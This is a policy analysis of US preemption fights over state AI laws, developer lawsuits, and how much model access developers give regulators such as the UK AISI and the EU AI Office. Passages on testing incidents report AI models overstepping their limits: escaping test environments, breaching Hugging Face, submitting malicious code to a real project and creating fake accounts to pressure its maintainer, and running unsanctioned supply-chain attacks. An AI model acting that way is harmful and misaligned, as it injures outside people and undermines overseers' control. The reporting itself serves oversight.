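On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme's money. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeating the president's complaint that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

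None of this displaced a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that only Congress can do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. No court has yet adopted the agency's theory, so for now it is mainly a warning to states.

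The administration also went back to Congress, publishing a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft to write the executive order's single rulebook into law, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, Tech Times, citing Axios, reported that the White House was offering to support a children's online safety bill in return for preemption of some state AI laws.

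Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned part of the draft into the narrower FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the House on 23 July and referred to two committees. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version that would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

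| Proposal | What states would lose | What federal law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | AI laws, for ten years | Nothing in their place |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The power to adopt new AI rules, for three years | Outside safety audits of large developers twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The power to impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Published safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
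| FRONTIER Act, summary of November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The full text was still to come when Trahan released the summary |

Each proposal was narrower than the last, and those from June 2026 onward would replace state duties with federal ones. A developer might well find the FRONTIER Act more burdensome than SB 53. The federal bill requires audits, which California dropped. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, far above California's maximum.

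In return, no federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds except through the emergency procedure, and a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order.

The July version leaves a good deal to interpretation. It bars "new substantive obligations", which suggests that duties already in force would survive. But Illinois passed its audit requirement before the bill was introduced and will not apply it until 2028, so lawyers could argue over whether the requirement is new. The bill's savings clauses also preserve generally applicable law, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing.

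In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. SB 53 remains fully in force in the meantime, and a pending bill does not excuse developers from complying with it.

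### Lawsuits against state laws

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought two suits against state AI laws. Neither concerns a catastrophic-risk law such as SB 53.

The California case is about AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in the federal court for the Central District of California under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. On 5 March 2026 the judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and it has stayed in force. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute argued in its 22 July brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the public needs this kind of disclosure.

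xAI had more success in Colorado, where in April 2026 it challenged the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. xAI argued that the law forced developers to build official views on diversity into their products, and the Justice Department added an equal protection claim. On 27 April, after Colorado's attorney general had joined the request to pause the case, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction.

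The law was repealed before any ruling on it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement based on transparency, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge delays it. EPIC said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis and the tech industry had wanted changes ever since Polis signed the original law, and that he published a replacement framework in March, before xAI sued. These dates do not support crediting the lawsuit with this result, though it may have added urgency, and it ensured that nobody would enforce the old law while legislators negotiated. California, by contrast, defended its law and has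 kept it so far.

xAI sued each state's attorney general in a federal court in that state, which is the ordinary place to bring a constitutional challenge, so its choice of courts provides little evidence about forum shopping. An assessor would have more to explain if a developer sought a sympathetic judge in a third state.

### State powers that do not depend on AI laws

States can also apply their general consumer protection laws to developers. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of an investigation by a coalition of states. Tech Times, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the subpoena sought documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, older users and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users. OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively.

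The subpoena is only a demand for evidence, but it shows how much the effect of a preemption law depends on its wording. Advertising claims and the handling of health data are traditional consumer protection matters. Sycophancy, however, comes from how a developer trains and tests its model, so an investigation of it could count as a forbidden state AI rule under a broadly worded federal law. The FRONTIER Act's clause on generally applicable law would probably protect most of the New York investigation. The deemed compliance that OpenAI requested in its 2025 letter would not clearly have affected the investigation, since the letter concerned frontier model safety.

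In October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the coordinated complaints allege that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the complaints share large identical passages and the same counsel. There is no public evidence that the suits grew out of the June subpoena. They do show that regulators also choose forums, since filing separately gave OpenAI eight cases to defend.

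### The case for one rulebook

Companies complain most about the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even a company subject to few of these laws has to work out which ones apply.

Frontier developers can point to real differences between the rules that bind them. According to CSIS, New York's law requires them to report an incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days and the EU code sets four deadlines. During an emergency, engineers may have to work through several definitions of an incident before they know which deadline applies. A single report to a single office would be simpler and might sooner reach someone able to help.

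In SB 53, California's legislature accepted the argument for a single set of rules within the state. The law overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If differing city rules are a bad way to govern this technology, Congress can reasonably ask why differing state rules are better.

Lehane also argued that Chinese companies are unlikely to obey state laws and would gain if those laws slowed their American competitors. This argument is weaker because it also applies to a federal safety law, so it supports lighter rules in general more than it supports federal rules.

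In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. This revenue depends on the assumptions that state laws slow adoption, that preemption would speed it up, that faster adoption would raise productivity, and that tax receipts would rise as a result. CCIA itself supplied the assumptions about adoption and productivity.

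Each link is plausible, but the true figure could still be far lower. The estimate also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it cannot show what the country would gain by displacing SB 53, which imposes duties only on companies that train the largest models. Because it measures effects on the federal budget, it also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent.

### The case against it

Critics reply that the count of bills exaggerates the burden on frontier developers. Shaw (2026) notes in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the state laws of 2025 covered subjects from deepfakes and data privacy to automated hiring. Only a few govern how companies build frontier models, and these resemble one another. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared: to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and mitigate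 them. A developer can do most of that work once and reuse it.

This similarity makes separate state laws cheaper to obey and a federal law easier to write. CSIS suggests letting the states' experiments inform a federal law instead of treating them as an obstacle. The record on audits fits this view. California and New York removed outside evaluation from their bills, Illinois made audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act then proposed them for the whole country. If the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025, the three state laws would probably not have taken effect, and Congress would have had fewer state rules to draw on.

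The objection I find hardest to answer is that OpenAI and the White House both argued for setting state rules aside before any general federal law on frontier AI existed. nomadsvagabonds accepts that a strong national law would be better than a patchwork of state rules, but argues that preemption is justified only if the federal standard protects people at least as well as the states do. The moratorium failed that test. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closer, though Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations (California has one).

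Some critics think Congress should never set an upper limit on regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Many state officials do want a federal law. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework in September. Supporting national rules is different from supporting preemption, so an assessor should not count a company or an official as favouring both without evidence.

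### Disagreement and spending among developers

Developers have taken different approaches. xAI went to court. OpenAI asked California to accept other authorities' frameworks and, in an August 2025 post, warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". Anthropic published a model transparency law for use at federal, state or international level. nomadsvagabonds reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Congress that leaving a regulatory vacuum could lead to extreme over-regulation after an accident.

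Anthropic was willing to accept state laws but did not necessarily want strict ones. CSIS ranks its proposal as one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks, and was surprised that it did not require developers to secure model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed more clearly about whether states should regulate than about how strict the rules should be. By 2026, both supported the Illinois law. OpenAI's public support does not show whether it had changed its mind about state regulation or liked this law because its equivalence clause is the broadest of the three.

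The trade groups are divided too. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the June draft and its preemption of state laws. CCIA, which had unsuccessfully asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad state AI law, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

On the limited evidence available, political spending has mostly favoured opponents of state rules. nomadsvagabonds wrote in 2025 that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and allied interests had pledged more than $100 million to fight state regulation. A founder's pledge does not show that the company donated, so attributing the money to OpenAI requires the campaign finance filings, which identify the donors.

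Shaw also reported that a nonprofit tied to the Information Technology Industry Council flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026, including senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Over three days, the aides attended tours, dinners and briefings with executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The Great American AI Act draft appeared four days after they returned. The trip gave industry access at a useful moment, but the 269-page draft could not have been written in those four days, and it included compulsory audits even though the council and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. Showing that the trip affected the bill would require earlier versions of the text and evidence of who asked for each change.

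## Comparing what a developer gives to each regulator

A developer needs help from Congress or a court to escape a state law, but it can decide alone to withhold a model from a government body that tests only by agreement. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable US organisations had access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

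A single refusal is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic gave other bodies, what it gave AISI before and afterwards, and what OpenAI did in the same months. An assessor can make those comparisons using an access record with one row for each combination of model and government body.

### Six things to record

The first entry is the exact model version. Anthropic has released four versions of Mythos this year, and journalists sometimes confuse them. For example, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the model was Mythos Preview. The same model can also have two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against dangerous biology and cybersecurity work. Anyone could therefore use the model that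 AISI did not receive, but only with those safeguards, so they could not see what it can do without them.

The second thing to record is which body received access. "Europe" could mean the AI Office or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not supervise developers. When Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had Mythos 5, the recipient was ENISA. The "comparable US organisations" that had Mythos 5.1 may well include CAISI, but TNW does not name them, so the record should not name them either.

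The next thing to compare is when each regulator got access, relative to the model's release. Publication dates are a poor substitute. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but readers can't tell from those dates when the tests began.

The depth of access varies widely. In 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). METR (2026), a private evaluator, had lighter access when it assessed Mythos 5.2, using an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) and some information from Anthropic. The comparison should also record the purpose of the access, because an office that uses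 a model to find software vulnerabilities does not necessarily learn how dangerous the model is. In May OpenAI began sharing a cybersecurity model with the AI Office under a plan to help European defenders (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

The record should also show whether a law required the access. There is no public evidence that a law required it for any row below. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, on access to major new models before and after release. The UK government signed memorandums with both companies in 2025. These arrangements are voluntary. SB 53 does not require developers to hand over models, and the European Commission's power to demand access began only in August.

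The last entry is who controls the published findings. AISI has published its own critical reports. METR drafted its summary of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A government body's results may also appear in a company's own document. For example, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for those models, lists a section of the card on testing by AISI.

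### The record for 2026

| Model and release | Body | When it had access | Depth | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | AISI | By April | Cyber tests, including a 32-step simulated attack | AISI's evaluation | TNW |
| Mythos Preview, April | European Commission | Still none on 12 May | None | The Commission's remarks on the talks | Schaefer |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | AI Office | From May | Use of the model, with briefings from OpenAI's engineers | OpenAI's offer | Schaefer |
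| Mythos 5, June | AISI | By July | Cyber safeguards off, internet access on | AISI's incident report and later analysis | Ticong |
| Mythos 5, June | ENISA | September, about three months after selected partners | Unknown | The fact of access | Euronews |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | "Comparable" US organisations | Before release | Unknown | The fact of access | TNW |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | AISI | Not before release | None before release | No pre-release findings | TNW |
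| GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September | AISI | Before release | Cyber safeguards off, in simulations | AISI's critical findings, 28 September | ITPro |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | METR (private) | By 23 September | API access and some information from Anthropic | A summary that Anthropic could edit | METR |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November | AISI | Probably before release | Unknown | A section of Anthropic's system card | Mowshowitz |
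| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | AISI | By 1 December, possibly before release | Cyber safeguards off | AISI's results | AISI |

### The November models

In late September it looked as if AISI would receive neither of the November models. On the 25th, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. For Anthropic, this would have been the second refusal within a month.

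AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, with the model's cyber safeguards off. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off, so OpenAI must have cooperated. Two weeks is a short time to test a model and write up the results, which makes access before release plausible but does not prove it.

The evidence is better for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's review of the system card appeared two days later. The card has a section on AISI testing, which the Mythos 5.1 card lacks. If that section reports tests of the new model, AISI must have had some version of it before Anthropic finished the card. It remains unclear when AISI received the model, how long it had access and which safeguards were active.

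How this fits with Kelly's report depends on which Anthropic model it was about. METR already had an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September. If Kelly's report was about that model, Anthropic later changed its decision or granted narrower access. If it was about another model, AISI may have missed two Anthropic models in a row and then received the third. Either way, this looks more like an interruption in cooperation than an end to it. TNW had suggested judging Anthropic by its next frontier launch, and by that test Mythos 5.1 now looks closer to an exception. AISI and the two developers could settle this by publishing the date when access to each model began.

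### Why the EU waited for Mythos

By 12 May the Commission had spent weeks asking for Mythos Preview and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. AISI had already published its evaluation, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it decided not to release the model generally because of a large increase in capabilities, and that it would use the model for defensive security work with a limited set of partners. This is a good reason for a short list of partners, but it does not explain why the list consisted mainly of US companies, or why it included a British institute but not the Commission.

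Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with the least risk of leaks and bureaucracy. AISI had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The AI Office's shortage of staff makes this plausible. But OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model with the same office that month, so the shortage did not rule out cooperation. Anthropic may have considered Mythos more dangerous than OpenAI's model, and an office that is ready to use one model may not be ready to protect a more dangerous one.

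The US government was also an obstacle. Schaefer reported that it opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Anthropic could not easily ignore this, because it had already clashed with the government over military uses of its models and had lost out on a deal for classified networks. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that if Washington was limiting the EU's access, the problem was European sovereignty. In that case, at least part of the blame would belong to Washington rather than Anthropic.

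These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show how much each one mattered. In May, Anthropic also had no legal duty that the Commission could enforce.

The legal position has changed since then. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, is on general release. The September system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. If Fable 5.1 is on the EU market, the Commission has a good argument that its powers cover the underlying model, whether or not Anthropic offers Mythos in Europe. It would still have to meet the conditions for an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA has no such powers and received Mythos 5 only after months of talks. On 10 September it still did not have Mythos 5.1.

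### The June export-control order

The export-control order of 12 June covered only non-US citizens, but Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, and pointed to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. ITPro reported that Anthropic complied but thought the problem was narrow at most.

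Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organisations, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these organisations. The controls on Fable 5 ended in July. According to ITPro, Anthropic got them lifted by tightening its safeguards and offering the US government expanded early access.

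OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6, limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared information about those partners with the authorities.

Lawfare argued in an October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. The events of June come close to licensing, in which a company needs permission before it can sell something. Anthropic could not sell Mythos 5 again until the government agreed to a set of customers. OpenAI held back a model without being ordered to, so a request from Washington may now be enough to delay a release.

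There are also reasons to hesitate before calling this licensing. The June executive order on voluntary early access disclaims any licensing requirement. The government acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic had released them, whereas a licensing authority decides before release. A licence applicant would also normally know what to submit, which standard to meet and how to appeal, but the public accounts of June describe no such procedure.

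The government did have a veto over the models concerned, and "licensing" describes its effect fairly well. Whether there is a licensing *system* depends on what happened at later launches. The case for calling it one is much stronger if Anthropic needed consent to release Mythos 5.1 in September. If Anthropic only informed the government, what the government did in June looks more like an emergency measure.

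An assessor should also consider this episode when reading the access record. A company that offers early access in order to end an export control wants something in return. A developer may give more to the US government because that government can restrict its exports, even if the developer has no view on which country's testers are better or more lenient.

### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The company has given no reason, so an assessor can only check the possible reasons against the known facts.

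A formal export restriction does not seem enough to explain the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was also limited to selected US organisations after the government's review, yet AISI was able to test it. ENISA, another foreign body, gained access to Mythos 5 in the same month the dispute became public. Washington may have set a stricter rule for Mythos 5.1, but nobody has reported one.

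Informal pressure is harder to rule out. UK officials told the *Financial Times* that they feared a wider protectionist shift and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks more refusals will follow because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, a British institute that depends on early access to American models could look like a foreign attempt to govern American technology.

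OpenAI's conduct is hard to reconcile with that account. OpenAI answers to the same government, yet it let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. Washington could have pressed Anthropic, which it had forced to withdraw its models in June, and not OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that it did.

Security is the most respectable explanation, because AISI's tests of Mythos 5 had gone wrong that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and had the cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted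 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The code was rejected, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause could have covered AISI. It did not cover all outside testing, since Trajectory Labs, a private contractor, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1. But its testing was much less risky than what AISI had been doing, because it used isolated tasks with the safeguards on.

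The important missing fact is what the US organisations did with Mythos 5.1. If they ran cyber tests with the safeguards off, Anthropic would need to explain why the US organisations' containment was better than AISI's. If they tested something else, the pause might explain the whole difference.

Differences in capacity explain very little of the decision. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and called the decision a "worrying precedent".

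AISI published its incident report on 4 August, four weeks before the release, but that timing is weak evidence of retaliation. AISI also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions that summer, and OpenAI still submitted its next model. In October, Anthropic and AISI published their analyses of the incident on the same day, which companies don't usually do with a regulator they have decided to punish.

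If the *Financial Times* report is right, Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 was selective cooperation, because AISI's US counterparts could examine the model before release and AISI could not, though both have a comparable interest in what a model can do in a cyberattack. The term does not imply a bad motive. The entry for Anthropic's stated reason should read "none given".

### Who signed the EU code of practice

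Developers could also choose how much of the EU's code of practice to accept. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In August 2025 the Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

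Companies can sign the code later, so an assessor should check the Commission's current list of signatories and note the date. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 still named the code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

xAI's choice resembles its conduct elsewhere. The company objected to the code's copyright rules, and it is fighting California's training-data law in court. This suggests a consistent objection to certain duties, whichever authority imposes them. Forum shopping would look different, because the company would accept a duty from one regulator and resist the same duty from another.

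The AI Act still applies to xAI and Meta, though both declined the simpler way of demonstrating compliance. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta has to do this for all its duties. They also gave up the lighter questioning that comes with the simpler way.

Signing the code is also poor evidence of how much a regulator gets to see. Anthropic signed the whole code, but the Commission did not get access to Mythos Preview. The code usually requires outside evaluation, but the evaluator does not have to be a government body. Anthropic describes external testing in its card as part of its compliance framework, and the organisations that tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were private: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. A developer could therefore follow the code without giving any government tester a model.

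### What a regulator loses by relying on goodwill

The most immediate loss is the chance to test a model before release, when the developer can still change its safeguards. Ticong notes that AISI and its US counterpart had used this period to try to break early versions of Anthropic's protections, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response. A test after release can find the same weakness, but by then customers and attackers have the model.

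AISI also loses the ability to compare one model with the next. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it ran simulated hacking exercises and checked how often the model attacked targets outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI could see this trend only because it had tested all three models.

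For Mythos 5.1, the equivalent figures at first came from Anthropic. The company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Anthropic may have measured this large improvement accurately, but when the model came out, the public had only the company's figures to show that the problem AISI had discovered was shrinking. In October, seven weeks after the release, AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario, which supported Anthropic's account.

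A body that depends on invitations might also soften its findings to keep being invited. AISI's published work shows no sign of this. AISI reported the Mythos 5 incident while it still needed access to Anthropic's next model, and it published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra three days after the reports that OpenAI might stop cooperating. But outsiders cannot see whether AISI decided not to request a test or removed a sentence from a draft, so its published work is only partial evidence that it has not softened its findings.

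Voluntary cooperation has advantages as well. No US or UK law obliged Anthropic to give government researchers the deep access it described in 2025. A company required to submit to testing may hand over only what the law lists and let its lawyers answer the questions. The engineers on both sides might then learn less from each other than they did under the voluntary arrangement.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 case that AISI "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He is right about AISI's legal position, though the institute has still tested most of the models in the record. It cannot count on testing the next one, because no rule stops a developer from withdrawing access without notice or explanation, even to the model that the institute most needs to test.

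## Telling deliberate delay from ordinary legal defence

A developer can turn down AISI without giving a reason. It has to answer the European Commission's AI Office, but it can affect how long the office waits. Delays can arise at six points in a case, and at each one the company has a right that an honest defendant would also use. The durations below come from only a few cases, so they are a rough guide.

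| Where time goes | The company's right | Time in recent cases | Signs of delay for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answers | To query an unclear request, ask for more time and protect secrets | Weeks; each formal request sets a deadline | The same gaps after a second request; lateness without a reason |
| Whether the law applies | To argue that the conduct falls outside it | No fixed limit; possibly until a final court ruling | Withholding the facts until a court rules on the argument |
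| Who may act | To have the competent authority decide | 16 months from fine to annulment in Italy | Raising the objection late; later disputing the preferred authority's power too |
| Promises to end a case | To offer changes instead of fighting | About a month to agree; longer to check | Vague promises, missed dates, a new offer just before each decision |
| Appeals | To have a court review the decision | 16 months to almost four years at first instance | Repeated adjournments; arguments that higher courts have already rejected |
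| Postponing the law | To lobby legislators | About a year to win 16 months | A new reason each time the old one disappears |

One late letter is weak evidence of deliberate delay. Stalling is easier to infer if a company repeatedly sends late or incomplete answers, takes conflicting positions in different forums, or answers friendlier regulators faster.

### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

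In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The AI Office did not yet have the power to compel either company to explain.

Accounts differ on how the EU first heard about the incidents. A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it about them before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. But Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate* reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, thought the authorities had learned of the breach mainly from a corporate blog. The two accounts could both be right if the private notice was short and the blog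 post had the details. The dated notices would show whether the companies told the Commission first.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler (2026), who represents model providers, describes the office's approach before then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. The office can compare how quickly and fully each company answered, which gives it a useful benchmark.

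In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents. Both had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

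On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

### Whether either company stalled

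The public record does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic stalled. The requests went out in October and the Commission had both replies by 4 December, so neither company took more than about nine weeks. The deadlines are not public, so one of the companies may have replied late, but the Commission does not appear to have complained.

The shortcomings of the voluntary documents are also weak evidence of deliberate delay. A company that volunteers documents has to guess what the regulator wants, and its lawyers will usually advise against sending more than necessary. Even if the documents were helpful, the office had a reason to make a formal request, because it can then seek a fine for a misleading answer. Some gaps in a formal answer are legitimate. Under EU case law, a company can decline to answer a question if answering would mean admitting an infringement, but it still has to hand over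 existing documents.

According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission was asking for additional information. If this was a second round of questions after the October requests, the first answers may have been incomplete, or full enough to raise new questions. Comparing the two sets of letters would show which.

OpenAI's record on reporting incidents is more troubling. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and independent researchers made this public in September. Henning reports in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that a Commission spokesperson then confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

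It is less clear that OpenAI had to report its agents' activity on RubyGems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the report as required under the AI Act. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Henning notes that the threshold is not entirely clear. The Act's definition refers to results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, it probably did not have to report the activity under that definition. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt may not have done enough harm to count.

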